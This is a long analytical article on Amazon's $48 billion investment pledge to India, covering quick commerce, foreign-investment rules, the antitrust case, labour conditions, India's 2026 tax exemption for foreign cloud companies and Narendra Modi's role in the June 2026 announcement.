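Even $420 million is less than 2 per cent of the $27 billion. If Amazon spent $300 million on a similar programme every year until 2030, the total would be $1.5 billion, or about 6 per cent. If it raised the amount by 40 per cent a year, as it did in rupees between 2025 and 2026, the total would be only $3.3 billion.

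Ordinary running costs could make up most of the rest. At ₹93 to the dollar, five more years of pay at Amazon's Indian engineering company would cost about $10 billion, if pay stayed at its level in the year to March 2025. The marketplace company's costs other than pay and goods would add about another $10 billion, if they matched those of the five years to March 2024. If Amazon counts both, it could account for about three-quarters of the $27 billion without raising its annual spending.

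Amazon has not confirmed that it counts these costs, and some of the engineers may work for AWS. But by this calculation, Amazon could keep this part of its pledge while building far less than one would expect for $27 billion.

### The race to deliver in minutes

Amazon has a strong commercial reason to spend on delivery. Everyday essentials make up nearly half of the items it ships in India, and Indian shoppers increasingly buy these from quick-commerce services. The consultancy Redseer estimates that these services sold goods worth ₹11,000 crore in January 2026, twice as much as a year earlier (Business Today, 2026).

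The research firm Datum Intelligence expected online sales in the 2026 festive season to reach as much as ₹1.55 lakh crore, up 29 per cent, and quick commerce to increase its share of those sales from 12 to 16 per cent. On those figures, quick commerce would provide about 30 per cent of the growth.

The brokerage CLSA counted 3,536 dark stores, the small warehouses used for quick commerce, in India's ten largest cities, excluding Amazon's. The figures for Blinkit and Zepto below are estimates based on that total and CLSA's finding that Blinkit has close to 30 per cent of the stores.

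| Service | Dark stores in the ten largest cities | Cities served nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Blinkit | about 1,050 | more than 180 |
| Zepto | about 750 | no figure |
| Flipkart Minutes | 627 | more than 150 |
| Swiggy Instamart | 615 | no figure |
| BigBasket | 497 | no figure |
| Amazon Now | no figure | more than 120 |

Flipkart is growing quickly too. It says its quick-commerce business quadrupled in a year, and it planned to have about 1,500 small warehouses by the end of 2026. In June Amazon was aiming for more than 1,000.

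Amazon also competes with Reliance Retail, India's largest retail chain. Reliance can deliver orders from its own shops, so it doesn't need a new warehouse in every neighbourhood.

Amazon Now's share of quick-commerce orders is probably smaller than the 10 per cent that people familiar with the business reported to Business Standard in September. Its 700,000 orders a day would have been 9 per cent of the 7.8 million that Redseer counted in January. If the market kept growing at 95 per cent a year, it would have reached about 12 million orders a day by September, and Amazon's share would be about 6 per cent. The two estimates may define quick commerce differently, but Amazon is well behind the leaders by either estimate.

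The number of cities also makes Amazon's network look bigger than it is. Amazon Now doubled its number of cities in two weeks in September, but its small warehouses increased only from about 750 to 800, fewer than one for each new city. Amazon must be serving some of the new cities from buildings it already had, so reaching 300 cities may take less construction than it sounds.

Jassy's argument for Amazon Now is that it makes people shop more. He said in Mumbai that members of Prime, Amazon's paid delivery and video service, triple their shopping frequency once they start using Amazon Now (Kanchwala, 2026, *What We've Learned Building In India Is Now Helping Us Scale*). They don't necessarily spend three times as much, since a family might replace one weekly order with several small ones. But frequent customers are still valuable, and Amazon wants them to use its app rather than Blinkit's.

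Days after Amazon announced the 300-city target, a Bloomberg report linked the company's expansion to a $15 billion fall in the market value of Swiggy and Eternal, the owner of Blinkit (*Amazon’s Rapid Delivery Push Triggers $15 Billion Rout for Eternal, Swiggy*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

### The ban on selling its own stock

Indian law puts Amazon at a disadvantage against some of these rivals. Foreign investors may own an online marketplace outright, but they may not invest in an online shop that sells its own inventory to Indian consumers. Since February 2019, a marketplace also can't host a seller if it owns a stake in that seller or controls its inventory. A marketplace counts as controlling a seller's inventory if the seller buys more than a quarter of it from the marketplace or its sister companies.

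The ban on owning stock doesn't apply to companies that Indians own and control, such as Reliance. In 2025 Eternal, Blinkit's parent company, capped foreign ownership of its shares at 49.5 per cent, which allowed Blinkit to start owning stock. A company that owns its stock can buy in bulk from manufacturers, keep the retail margin and decide what goes on each shelf. Amazon instead has to persuade independent sellers to send their goods to its warehouses.

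This is particularly awkward in quick commerce. To offer a brand of shampoo within minutes across India, a seller has to keep hundreds of small warehouses stocked with it, which a small business can hardly do. A rule meant to protect small retailers therefore probably encourages Amazon to rely on a few large sellers.

The ban also used to cover exports. On 23 July 2026 the government lifted it for exports of goods made in India, a change Amazon had lobbied for over several months, according to VCCircle's *India govt relaxes e-commerce investment rules for exports in win for Amazon* (2026). Agrawal's *Unlocking FDI For 'Made In India' Exports* (2026) called the change a "limited but significant permission". The finance ministry added it to India's foreign-exchange rules on 2 September, according to Business Standard's *Finance Ministry notifies norms allowing e-commerce firms to maintain inventory*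 (2026).

Previously, a small maker of brass lamps who wanted to sell to Americans through Amazon had to remain the seller and bear the risk that the lamps would sit unsold in a foreign warehouse. Amazon can now buy the lamps in India and export them itself. This should help Amazon reach its export target and could lead it to build warehouses for its own export stock. It would have to keep that stock separate from anything it delivers to Indian customers, because it is still banned from selling its own stock in India.

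### The competition case

The Competition Commission of India, the country's antitrust regulator, began investigating Amazon and Flipkart in January 2020. A traders' group had accused them of promoting "preferred sellers" at the expense of smaller ones, according to DT Next's *CCI probe*. Both companies denied wrongdoing and went to court, which held up the investigation until 2021.

In August 2024 the commission's investigators concluded that both companies had broken competition law by favouring selected sellers and giving priority to certain listings. They also found against some of the sellers and several smartphone brands, according to Retail Systems' *Flipkart sellers challenge Indian antitrust probe in court*. The commission still had to hear the companies and decide whether to punish them.

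Lawsuits then stopped much of the process. In September 2024 the Karnataka High Court granted an interim stay to a group of the alleged preferred sellers. These sellers and others had objected to becoming parties to the case. The investigators had added around 13 sellers, according to Arvind, a reporter for the legal news site Bar and Bench. The commission told the Supreme Court that the lawsuits were meant to "debilitate and scuttle" its investigation, according to Outlook Business' *Supreme Court To Hear CCI's Plea To Transfer Amazon, Flipkart’s Cases*.

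In January 2025 the Supreme Court sent 24 petitions from several courts to Karnataka so that one judge could hear them together. The judge finished hearing arguments and reserved judgment on 10 April 2026 (Singhania, 2026, *Karnataka High Court Reserves Orders On Pleas Challenging CCI Probe*). The main issue was whether investigators may add parties during an investigation, which has little to do with whether Amazon favoured anyone. The commission had not reached a final decision on the question of favouritism more than six years after the investigation began.

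An order to change how Amazon treats sellers could affect its building plans more than a fine would. For example, if the commission required Amazon to give all sellers equal access to its fastest deliveries, Amazon might have to fit goods from many more sellers into its small warehouses.

Amazon won a separate competition case in May 2026. The Supreme Court cancelled a ₹202 crore (about $22 million) penalty over Amazon's purchase of a stake in the Indian company Future Coupons, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court sets aside CCI’s ₹202 crore penalty on Amazon*. The ruling doesn't settle the dispute over preferred sellers.

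The Enforcement Directorate, which investigates financial crime, has examined a related accusation that Amazon and Flipkart got round the limits on foreign ownership by indirectly controlling some of their sellers, according to NE Herald's *E-retailers on Amazon, Flipkart challenge CCI probe on anti-competitive practices*. The accusation could be the more serious threat to Amazon's business model, because those limits are the reason it operates as a marketplace.

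### Delivery workers

App-based workers' unions called a national strike on 31 December 2025 that included Amazon delivery workers. They wanted higher pay, social security and an end to ten-minute deliveries, which they said endangered riders. Warehouse workers have also complained about the pace of work. In 2024, workers at Manesar, near Delhi, said managers had made them pledge not to take toilet or water breaks until they met their targets. Amazon called it an isolated incident.

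Amazon's main answer to concerns about delivery workers has been better benefits. In May Amazon (2026) increased insurance for nearly 90,000 of them:

- up to ₹1.5 lakh (about $1,600) for hospital treatment
- up to ₹10,000 (about $110) for other medical expenses
- up to ₹10 lakh (about $10,750) for accidents.

Sammaan adds scholarships for workers' children, road-safety measures and help with claiming government benefits. It also expands Amazon's air-conditioned rest centres, which competitors' riders can use too. Amazon says the first 100 centres serve more than 150,000 delivery workers a month, or about 50 a day at each centre.

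These are real improvements, especially for a rider who breaks a leg or has to work through a heatwave. They don't raise pay, though, and do little to reduce the pressure to deliver quickly. Amazon says it is using AI to divide routes more fairly and prompt drivers to take breaks, which comes closer to addressing the unions' complaint. But it is also promising to bring delivery within minutes to 300 cities, which will put more riders under that pressure.

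### Small traders

India's small shopkeepers have opposed Amazon for years. The Confederation of All India Traders accuses foreign-owned platforms of using their parent companies' money to sell below cost until local shops close. In 2024 a federation of consumer-goods distributors said that quick commerce had closed about 200,000 neighbourhood shops in a year. The federation has an interest in the dispute, and its figure predates Amazon's quick-commerce service, Amazon Now, which competes for the same customers.

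In July 2026 an association of online sellers complained to the competition commission that Flipkart favoured 33 sellers and was really selling its own stock, according to Prokerala's *Retailers' association seeks CCI probe into Flipkart over alleged unfair practices* (2026). Flipkart said it complied with the law. The complaint closely resembles the accusations Amazon faces.

Amazon replies that its marketplace gives small businesses customers they could not reach from a shop. That is true of many sellers, and the new warehouses should help those in smaller cities. The argument applies less to a grocer who sells only to people nearby and has nothing to gain from nationwide delivery.

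The government still seems to side with the grocers on the rule that matters most to them, the ban on foreign investment in inventory-based e-commerce. When it relaxed the ban for exports, it kept it for domestic sales and said the change would not harm small retailers, according to Prokerala's *Govt allows FDI in inventory-based e-commerce model exclusively for exports* (2026).

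## India's tax exemption for foreign cloud companies

India's government has been more generous to foreign cloud companies than to foreign retailers. In the budget of 1 February 2026, finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman proposed that foreign companies serving customers worldwide from Indian data centres pay no Indian tax on that income until 2047. The exemption took effect on 1 April, after Amazon had pledged $35 billion and before it announced another $13 billion in June.

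### Why cloud companies feared Indian tax

Under most tax treaties, India can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, which usually means a fixed place where it does business. A sales office clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a server does, especially when another company owns the server.

*Rewiring digital nexus* (Vasudevan, Bharadwaj and Manaktala, 2026) explains that Indian rulings gave cloud companies reason to worry. In 2007 a Delhi tax tribunal held that computer terminals in travel agents' offices gave Galileo International, a foreign booking company, a permanent establishment in India. In 2018 another tax body reached a similar conclusion about Mastercard's machines at its Indian customers' premises. An Indian subsidiary owned the machines, but the tax body gave more weight to Mastercard's control of them and their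 use in its main business.

By the same reasoning, a company that served a customer in Singapore from a rented server in Mumbai might owe Indian tax on part of the profit. It could avoid the risk by using a server in Singapore. Business Today's *Govt clarifies data centre tax holiday, sets conditions for foreign cloud firms* (2026) named AWS, Google and Microsoft among the companies with this concern.

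### How the exemption works

The law divides the business among three companies:

1. An Indian company runs the data centre and sells its services to the foreign cloud company. It pays ordinary Indian tax on its profit.
2. The foreign company uses the data centre to provide cloud services to customers around the world. It pays no Indian tax on this income, provided it doesn't own or operate any part of the data centre.
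3. An Indian reseller handles all sales to customers in India and pays ordinary tax on its own profit.

The exemption lasts 21 tax years, from April 2026 to March 2047.

If the data-centre company and the foreign cloud company belong to the same group, the group could set a very low price for the data-centre company's services, leaving little profit in India to tax. Tax officials normally check such prices against what independent companies would charge, which can lead to years of argument. To avoid this, the budget offered a safe harbour, under which officials accept the price if the data-centre company's operating profit is at least 15 per cent of its operating costs.

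The safe harbour is optional and less permanent than the exemption. Under the Income Tax Department's *Safe harbour for eligible international transactions* (2026), it applies in blocks of three years, and the government can modify it. A company planning for 2047 therefore can't be sure that 15 per cent will still be enough in the 2030s.

According to the Income Tax Department's *FAQs Budget 2026*, the exemption also covers a foreign company's income from sales to Indian customers through a local reseller. On that reading, India taxes the reseller's margin but not the foreign company's profit from supplying it. Bloomberg Tax's *India Unveils 20-Year Tax Break to Woo Global Data Centers* (2026) instead reported that the exemption covered only services delivered out of India and that sales to Indian users through a local unit would be taxable.

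Vasudevan and colleagues think a company selling storage or computing power can make a good case for this reading. They are less sure about a streaming service that uses an Indian data centre only to store its films, because its subscribers pay mainly for the films. Amazon's Prime Video could therefore have a weaker case than AWS.

### An example with $100 million of costs

Suppose a foreign cloud company has an Indian subsidiary whose data centre costs $100 million a year to run, including depreciation on the buildings and servers. Under the safe harbour, the subsidiary charges its parent $115 million and reports a profit of $15 million.

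Most large Indian companies can choose a basic tax rate of 22 per cent. A surcharge adds 10 per cent to the tax, as PRS Legislative Research's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* notes, and a levy for health and education adds another 4 per cent to the result:

22% × 1.10 × 1.04 = 25.17%

The subsidiary's tax is therefore about $3.8 million. The remaining figures in the table are invented. The parent receives $140 million from customers abroad and $60 million from its Indian reseller. It pays the subsidiary $115 million and has $35 million of other costs.

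| Company | Income | Costs | Profit | Indian tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre subsidiary | $115 million | $100 million | $15 million | $3.8 million |
| Indian reseller | $64 million | $62 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Foreign parent | $200 million | $150 million | $50 million | none |

The three companies together make $67 million and pay India $4.3 million in tax, or 6.4 per cent. The parent may still owe tax in its home country on its $50 million.

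The parent's tax bill without the exemption is hard to estimate. India taxes foreign companies at a basic rate of 35 per cent, but it could tax only the profit that came from a permanent establishment there. If officials attributed half of the $50 million to India, the tax would be $8.75 million before surcharges. If they accepted that the subsidiary's $15 million already covered everything done in India, the parent would owe nothing, and the exemption would only have spared it from having to argue the point.

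Accounts of the budget also mention a tax rate of 0.7 per cent, which does not apply to cloud income. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Exemption from Minimum Alternate Tax (MAT) to All Non-Residents* (2026), it is for foreign companies that keep electronic components in bonded warehouses, where importers can store goods before paying customs duty. The safe harbour for those companies assumes a profit of 2 per cent of the invoice value, and a 35 per cent tax on that profit comes to 0.7 per cent of the invoice value. In August Parliament fully exempted some of this income, for components supplied to contract manufacturers of phones, computers and servers.

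### From the budget to the August amendment

The Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, passed the Finance Bill on 25 March 2026. In its original form, the exemption required the government to name the foreign company in a formal notification. The data centre also needed a notification, and it had to be part of an approved scheme and be owned and operated by an Indian company.

Parliament dropped many of these conditions on 10 August. The amending law removed both notifications and the approved scheme, and allowed the Indian operator to lease its data centre. It received the president's assent a week later, according to Outlook Business' *Amendment to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent* (2026), and the changes to the exemption apply from 1 April. TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* reproduces the official explanation,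 which was that the information companies must file would be a sufficient check.

The leasing change could matter a great deal to Amazon, which usually leases its data centres outside the United States. Under the original law, a leased building in Mumbai might not have qualified even if Amazon's Indian subsidiary ran everything inside it.

The Lok Sabha's *The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* (2026) also requires a data centre to satisfy "such other conditions as may be prescribed", but the government does not appear to have prescribed any by early December. It issued the rules for another exemption in the budget, for foreign experts working in India, only on 30 November, according to Business Today's *Five years of tax exemption on foreign income* (2026).

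### What it is worth to Amazon

AWS would be eligible for the exemption, according to *India courts Big Tech cloud giants, shields local players with reseller rule* (Patel, 2026). Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether it will use it. The company already has separate Indian companies for data centres and AWS sales, so it may not need to reorganise much.

Control of the servers could be a bigger problem. Dani, Chowdhury and Kapoor warn in *Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026* that a foreign company with significant control over servers in India could still have a permanent establishment and lose the exemption. The law doesn't define what it means to "own" or "operate" a data centre. AWS designs some of its own chips and writes the software that runs its cloud, so it would need to show that its Indian subsidiary actually operates the data centres. It would also be safer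 for the subsidiary to own the chips.

The reseller could become a permanent establishment of the foreign company if it regularly negotiated contracts on that company's behalf. A team of the foreign company's employees working at the reseller could also become one.

Amazon's Indian accounts indicate how much tax it would still pay. In the year to March 2025, its data-centre company had running costs and depreciation of roughly ₹7,400 crore, or $880 million at that year's exchange rate. If it had sold all its services to a foreign Amazon company at the safe-harbour margin, it would have made a profit of about $132 million and owed $33 million in tax at the 25.17 per cent rate. If the new building programme raised the company's costs to $3 billion a year, the tax would be about $113 million.

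The saving is much harder to estimate because Amazon doesn't publish the profit AWS makes from its Indian regions. Many of the customers there are Indian, so the exemption might be worth fairly little to AWS at present if it covered only services to customers abroad. But the tax department reads it as also covering what AWS's foreign company earns from the Indian reseller, which could be a large share of the profit.

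The exemption could be worth more if AWS begins to serve many foreign customers from India. Vaibhav Gupta of the tax firm Dhruva Advisers said in GDN Online's *Tax relief for foreign firms using local data centres* that companies would no longer need to worry about Indian tax on their global income just because they used a data centre there. AWS has data centres nearer to most of its foreign customers, so ordinary websites and databases may stay where they are. Training an AI model is easier to move, since it doesn't matter much if the results take a fraction of a second longer to arrive.

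### Did the exemption bring the extra $13 billion?

Amazon added the $13 billion less than three months after the exemption took effect, and all of it was for the part of the business that the exemption favours. One would expect this if lower tax risk had made Indian data centres more attractive.

But Amazon had other reasons to spend more. It was short of data centres and was sharply increasing its capital spending worldwide. Its Indian cloud plan grew by a larger proportion than its worldwide spending, but that plan probably dated from 2023 and was due for an increase, with or without a tax change.

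Google and Microsoft had also made their large pledges to India in late 2025, before the exemption existed. They had little public reason to expect it. Before the budget, officials quoted in A2Z Taxcorp's *Budget 2026-27 may include clarifications on taxation of data centres* thought any clarification was unlikely to "exempt any income".

The exemption was also less useful to Amazon in June than after the August amendment, because AWS still needed a notification and its leased data centres might not have qualified. If tax had been the deciding factor, Amazon could have waited for the amendment, though it may have known one was coming.

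The exemption may well have helped, but the dates alone can't show whether it added $13 billion, $1 billion or nothing. A statement from Amazon linking its investment to the exemption would be better evidence, as would company accounts showing that its Indian data centres had begun to do much more work for customers abroad.

### Lost revenue and fairness

The government's main argument is that data centres are expensive, take years to pay for themselves and could go to other countries. The Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) cites United Nations figures showing that in 2025 data centres made up more than a fifth of the worldwide value of new greenfield projects, which foreign investors build from scratch.

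This argument is strongest when the data centres serve foreign customers. If the exemption brings in work that would otherwise have gone to Singapore, India loses no tax on the cloud company's profit, because it would not have collected any otherwise. It gains tax from the data-centre company, some construction work and some business for suppliers.

The argument for the exemption is much weaker for Indian customers. A payment company that must keep its records in India will use an Indian data centre with or without the exemption. If the foreign cloud company's profit from that customer is also exempt, India may be giving up tax for very little in return.

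Some of the benefit will also go to projects that companies had already decided to build. In February, before the exemption became law, the Press Information Bureau put data-centre investment already under way at nearly $70 billion. It did not estimate the revenue India would lose. A tax exemption also cannot supply everything a data centre needs. The Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* points to electricity grids, network connections and the difficulty of buying land.

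Indian cloud companies have the clearest complaint, because the exemption is only for foreign ones. An Indian company that did the work of all three companies in the example would owe about $16.9 million on its $67 million profit, nearly four times as much as the foreign group would pay India. The gap would be smaller if the foreign parent paid tax at home. At an assumed 15 per cent, it would owe $7.5 million there, none of which would go to India, bringing the group's total to $11.8 million.

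Indian companies that run data centres are in a better position because they pay the same tax as a foreign group's Indian subsidiary and may gain customers. Nxtra, the data-centre company of the Indian telecoms group Airtel, called the budget measures a game-changer, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Dangles Long Tax Holiday to Woo Global Cloud Giants*. The reseller requirement also gives Indian companies some business, but perhaps not much, because a foreign group can set up its own Indian reseller.

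Opposition members raised concerns about the exemption in the March debate. Sitharaman replied that it came with "structural conditionalities", according to MyInd's *$70 billion data centre push takes centre stage* (2026). That answer became less convincing in August, when the government removed the notifications and the approved scheme. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, welcomed the change. It had argued that the exemption should not be used to impose wider conditions on investment, capacity or sourcing, as IANS's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) reported. The government can still add conditions for data centres in rules it has yet to issue.

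## Narendra Modi's part in the commitment

Modi's government granted the tax exemption, but in July 2026 parts of the press credited Modi himself with bringing in Amazon's money. According to The Next Web's *Macron and Modi are winning the AI infrastructure race with text messages* (4 July), he "secured $48 billion from Amazon after a direct meeting with CEO Jassy".

"Secured" could mean that Modi persuaded Amazon to spend more than it had planned, or only that Amazon chose to announce its plans when its chief executive met him. The Next Web evidently means that he persuaded Amazon, since it also claims that personal diplomacy is deciding the contest for AI data centres.

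### The July articles

The only evidence The Next Web gives for this is that Jassy met Modi in New Delhi and announced the figure. It doesn't report that Modi asked for or offered anything, or that Amazon had a smaller sum in mind beforehand. Nine days earlier, when Amazon's plan was the same, The Next Web's report on the announcement had called the investment "as much diplomatic as commercial" but described demand for AI computing as "the engine behind the number".

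The account of Modi courting technology executives seems to have started with the American business channel CNBC. Skai.gr's Greek report of 4 July, *Από τον Μακρόν έως τον Μόντι, οι κυβερνήσεις στρώνουν το κόκκινο χαλί* (2026), cites CNBC as reporting that Modi had stepped up his efforts to attract them that year, and describes a personal "charm offensive". The Next Web doesn't name CNBC but tells much the same story, so it probably drew on CNBC's report too.

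Modi has certainly tried to charm AI companies. The Next Web reports that he met separately with the heads of 16 AI start-ups at India's AI summit in February 2026. But it mentions an Indian data-centre project for only one of them, OpenAI, which suggests that meeting Modi doesn't reliably lead to such a project.

The July articles pair Modi with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, but have much better evidence about Macron. According to Νιάκα (2026), in *Μακρόν και Μόντι πολιορκούν τις Big Tech*, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has said that Macron asked him for a meeting two months before SoftBank announced its French data centres and kept in touch by text message. Jassy described nothing similar in his remarks after meeting Modi.

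### What the two sides said on 25 June

Modi claimed a smaller role in the investment than The Next Web later credited him with. In his post and in his office's note on PMIndia (2026), he welcomed the investment, said it would create opportunities for young people and called it a sign of growing global interest in investing in India. Neither text mentions a negotiation. Although courtesy to a guest might explain the modest wording, his office would have had good reason to mention a negotiating success if there had been one.

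Amazon had almost certainly settled the amount before Jassy met Modi, as one would expect with $13 billion of new spending. In Amazon's account of the visit, Jassy "informed PM Modi" of the company's plans, and Jassy wrote on X that he had "shared" them. Both words suggest that the figure was already decided. Amazon also published a long statement that day, with details of its cloud services, warehouses and welfare scheme for delivery workers, and ANI was reporting the main figures by 2.35 pm.

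The two sides could still have bargained earlier. Officials and company staff normally prepare for a meeting like this, and the prime minister's office could have told Amazon beforehand that it hoped for a bigger figure. But neither side mentions such a request in its account.

Amazon attributed the commitment to customer demand. In the Amazon statement, Jassy said the company was investing to keep up with "strong demand" from its Indian customers and to support national priorities such as jobs and exports. He told reporters after the meeting that "we have so much demand here" for cloud computing and AI. In a television interview the same day, *Amazon Doubles Down On India* (2026), Shereen Bhan of CNBC-TV18 asked him where the extra $13 billion would go. He said largely to AWS, and attributed the extra investment to "the pace at which AI is growing", particularly in India.

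A chief executive would probably say this whatever the real reason, since shareholders would not like to hear that he had committed $13 billion to please a prime minister. They were already asking when Amazon's spending on AI would pay off. But independent evidence supports his explanation, as AWS's sales were growing by 28 per cent a year at the time and the company was short of data centres around the world.

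Jassy thanked Modi for his leadership, called his vision over the past 12 years "just remarkable" and said Modi had "so many ideas" for improving the country. He was praising how Modi had governed India, and probably didn't mean that Modi had changed Amazon's plans.

### Whether they discussed tax

AI Magazine reported that India was offering long-term tax breaks to large AI companies, "which were discussed with Amazon's Andy recently". It gave no source and did not say who discussed them with Jassy or on what date, so the report is weak evidence that Modi raised the subject on 25 June.

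Amazon said the meeting covered its long-term role in India and its progress on pledges that support Modi's vision of an "Atmanirbhar and Viksit" (self-reliant and developed) country. Neither Amazon's account nor the shorter note from Modi's office mentions tax. This is weak evidence that tax wasn't discussed, because public summaries of such meetings usually leave out anything a company has asked for.

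The tax exemption for foreign cloud companies was already law when the two men met, but Parliament didn't loosen its conditions until 10 August. If they did discuss tax, those conditions were a possible topic. On 23 July the government also allowed foreign-owned online shops to hold stock for export. Both legal changes were useful to Amazon and came within seven weeks of the meeting.

The government could well have made both changes without the meeting. Amazon had been lobbying for the export change well before June, and the tax amendment helped all foreign cloud companies. A trade of favours is possible, but the only evidence for it is the dates, which fit ordinary lobbying just as well.

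### How much the meeting could have added

Amazon had announced $35 billion of the $48 billion in December, at its own conference for small businesses. The June meeting can't have secured that money, so even if Modi was responsible for the whole increase, he added $13 billion, or 27 per cent of the total.

Amazon pledged the $35 billion in December, before Jassy had visited India as chief executive, so a trip by him to see Modi in Delhi did not prompt the pledge. Jassy had been in the job since 2021 but first visited India in that role in June 2026, according to The Tribune's *India will be where some of AI's most important applications are built*.

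Some of the $13 billion also appears to be for sites that Amazon chose before June. The data centres planned at Thane and Taloja could together cost more than $9 billion, which exceeds the roughly $8 billion that December's pledge included for cloud infrastructure across India. AWS bought the land at Taloja in late 2024.

Jassy's meeting with the prime minister could have increased the commitment even without any bargaining. Amazon had already announced the $35 billion, and an executive meeting a prime minister wants something new to announce. His staff may have brought forward a decision they would otherwise have made in the autumn, or rounded a figure up. The meeting probably affected the date more than the amount.

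### The meeting in Washington in 2023

Jassy had met Modi three years earlier, on 23 June 2023, during the prime minister's state visit to the United States. The official summary, narendramodi.in's *Prime Minister’s meeting with Andrew R. Jassy, President and CEO of Amazon* (2023), records that they discussed e-commerce and working together on logistics, and that Modi welcomed Amazon's efforts to bring small businesses online. It gives no investment figure, but Jassy wrote on Twitter that they had "discussed Amazon's commitment to invest $26 billion in India by 2030", as Telangana Today reported.

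Most of that $26 billion was money Amazon had already spent or promised, and probably only $2 billion to $3 billion was new. AWS had announced the largest part of the future spending in Mumbai a month before the meeting, and Amazon attributed that pledge to "growing customer demand for cloud services in India".

Other companies treated the state visit in much the same way. Kalra and Nidumolu reported commitments by two American chip companies, Applied Materials and Micron, during the trip. They also quoted Google as saying that it had "shared" its $10 billion fund for digitising India. Google had announced that fund in 2020, according to NewsX's *Inside 50 billion AI push*. A state visit gives companies an occasion to present their plans, whether new or old.

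Amazon made two of its largest pledges to India, AWS's $12.7 billion in May 2023 and the $35 billion in December 2025, without a meeting between Modi and its chief executive. The new money it announced around Modi's visits to Washington in 2016 and 2023 was about $3 billion or less each time. In January 2020, Jeff Bezos pledged $1 billion on a trip to India during which Modi didn't meet him.

The $13 billion added in June 2026 is the only large addition that Amazon has announced at a meeting with Modi. This supports the case for crediting him, but Amazon was also raising its spending on data centres almost everywhere that year.

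### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google also made large pledges to India in late 2025. Google announced $15 billion in October, at an event in Delhi with government ministers. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, met Modi in New Delhi on 9 December and pledged $17.5 billion. Amazon announced its $35 billion "just hours after" that meeting, according to Dhanam's *Amazon announces $35 billion India investment, doubling Microsoft’s pledge*.

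The headline totals aren't comparable because Amazon's includes warehouses and probably wages. The table shows only cloud and AI spending, divided by the number of years each pledge covers.

| Pledge | Cloud and AI spending | Years | Average per year | Did the chief executive meet Modi that day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | $15 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $3 billion | no |
| Microsoft, 9 December 2025 | $17.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | $4.4 billion | yes |
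| Amazon, 10 December 2025 | about $8 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $1.6 billion | no |
| Amazon, after the June 2026 increase | over $21 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $4.2 billion | yes |

Even these figures aren't fully comparable. Microsoft's pledge includes training and running costs as well as infrastructure. Google's covers a single AI hub in the southern city of Visakhapatnam, so it may leave out spending on its existing cloud regions in Mumbai and Delhi.

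The two pledges announced on the day of a meeting with Modi have the highest yearly averages in the table, which seems to support The Next Web. But the size of the pledges could easily explain the meetings, since a prime minister has little time and his office is more likely to find some for a chief executive who is bringing a very large sum. Four pledges by three companies are also too few to establish a pattern. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, met Modi in 2025 too, according to AI Magazine, but Intel made no pledge of comparable size.

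Competition between the companies explains Amazon's increase at least as well. After December, Amazon's plan for Indian cloud infrastructure was the smallest of the three, even though Amazon is the world's largest cloud company. The extra $13 billion brought it almost level with Microsoft. If Microsoft kept spending at the same rate for a fifth year, its total would be $21.9 billion, compared with Amazon's "over $21 billion".

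Amazon hasn't said that it was matching Microsoft, and the nearly equal amounts may be a coincidence. But Microsoft's pledge gives Amazon a commercial reason to build, because customers who sign up with Microsoft while AWS is short of capacity may not come back. Modi could still deserve some credit for encouraging the competition as a whole, but it would be hard to work out what share of Amazon's $13 billion to attribute to him.

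### Policy and goodwill

Modi has a better claim to credit for what his government has done than for anything he is known to have said to Jassy. He has been prime minister since 2014, almost as long as Amazon has been a retailer in India. Invezz's *From Amazon to Google* (2025) describes the government's "aggressive digitisation drive" as critical support for the foreign companies now investing there. As more people get bank accounts, digital payments and cheap mobile internet, Amazon.in gains customers and more Indian companies need AWS.

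His government has also made data centres a national goal. In February 2026 the minister for electronics and information technology said India hoped to attract as much as $200 billion of data-centre investment over the next few years (Roy, 2026, *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment*). Amazon's $21 billion would be about a tenth of that. The tax exemption the government had proposed two weeks earlier served the same goal.

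These policies may well have made Amazon's cloud plan larger. But they would have had the same effect if Modi and Jassy had never met, and Modi shares the credit with his ministers and the states. A data centre needs land, electricity and local permits, which are largely up to state governments. Jassy met Maharashtra's chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, on 24 June, the day before he met Modi. Telangana, the other state with an AWS region, is governed by Modi's main rivals and has allotted AWS more land than Amazon is known to have bought around Mumbai.

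The policy argument is also much weaker for the $27 billion Amazon plans to spend outside cloud infrastructure. Modi's government tightened the rules for foreign-owned marketplaces in 2019 and still doesn't let Amazon sell its own inventory to Indian shoppers. Amazon is expanding its retail business despite those rules.

Amazon also has reason to want Modi's goodwill. His government writes the foreign-investment rules and buys cloud services, and one of its agencies is examining whether Amazon broke the limits on foreign ownership. After the commerce minister publicly criticized Amazon in 2024, the company must have been relieved to hear Modi call its investment a record.

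Amazon's wish for this goodwill explains the joint announcement better than it explains the amount. Amazon may have added money to its plan to earn goodwill, in which case Modi would have raised the total without asking for anything. But adding even a tenth to the $13 billion would cost $1.3 billion, whereas announcing existing plans at a meeting with the prime minister costs almost nothing and brings much of the same benefit.

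### What Modi and Jassy gained from announcing it together

Modi saw the announcement as evidence that foreign companies had confidence in India, a sensitive subject after President Donald Trump called India's economy "dead" in 2025. When Microsoft and Amazon made their pledges that December, News Arena India's *India's big AI moment* (2025) presented them as a snub to Trump. Modi made the same point more mildly in June, when he said Amazon's investment showed the world's growing interest in India.

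His office also publicizes what executives say about him. PMIndia's *Andrew Jassy, CEO Amazon*, a page on the prime minister's website, consists of Jassy's praise for a "very good and productive conversation" and the goals he and Modi share. Voters who don't follow the difference between $13 billion and $48 billion will still understand that the head of Amazon thinks well of the prime minister.

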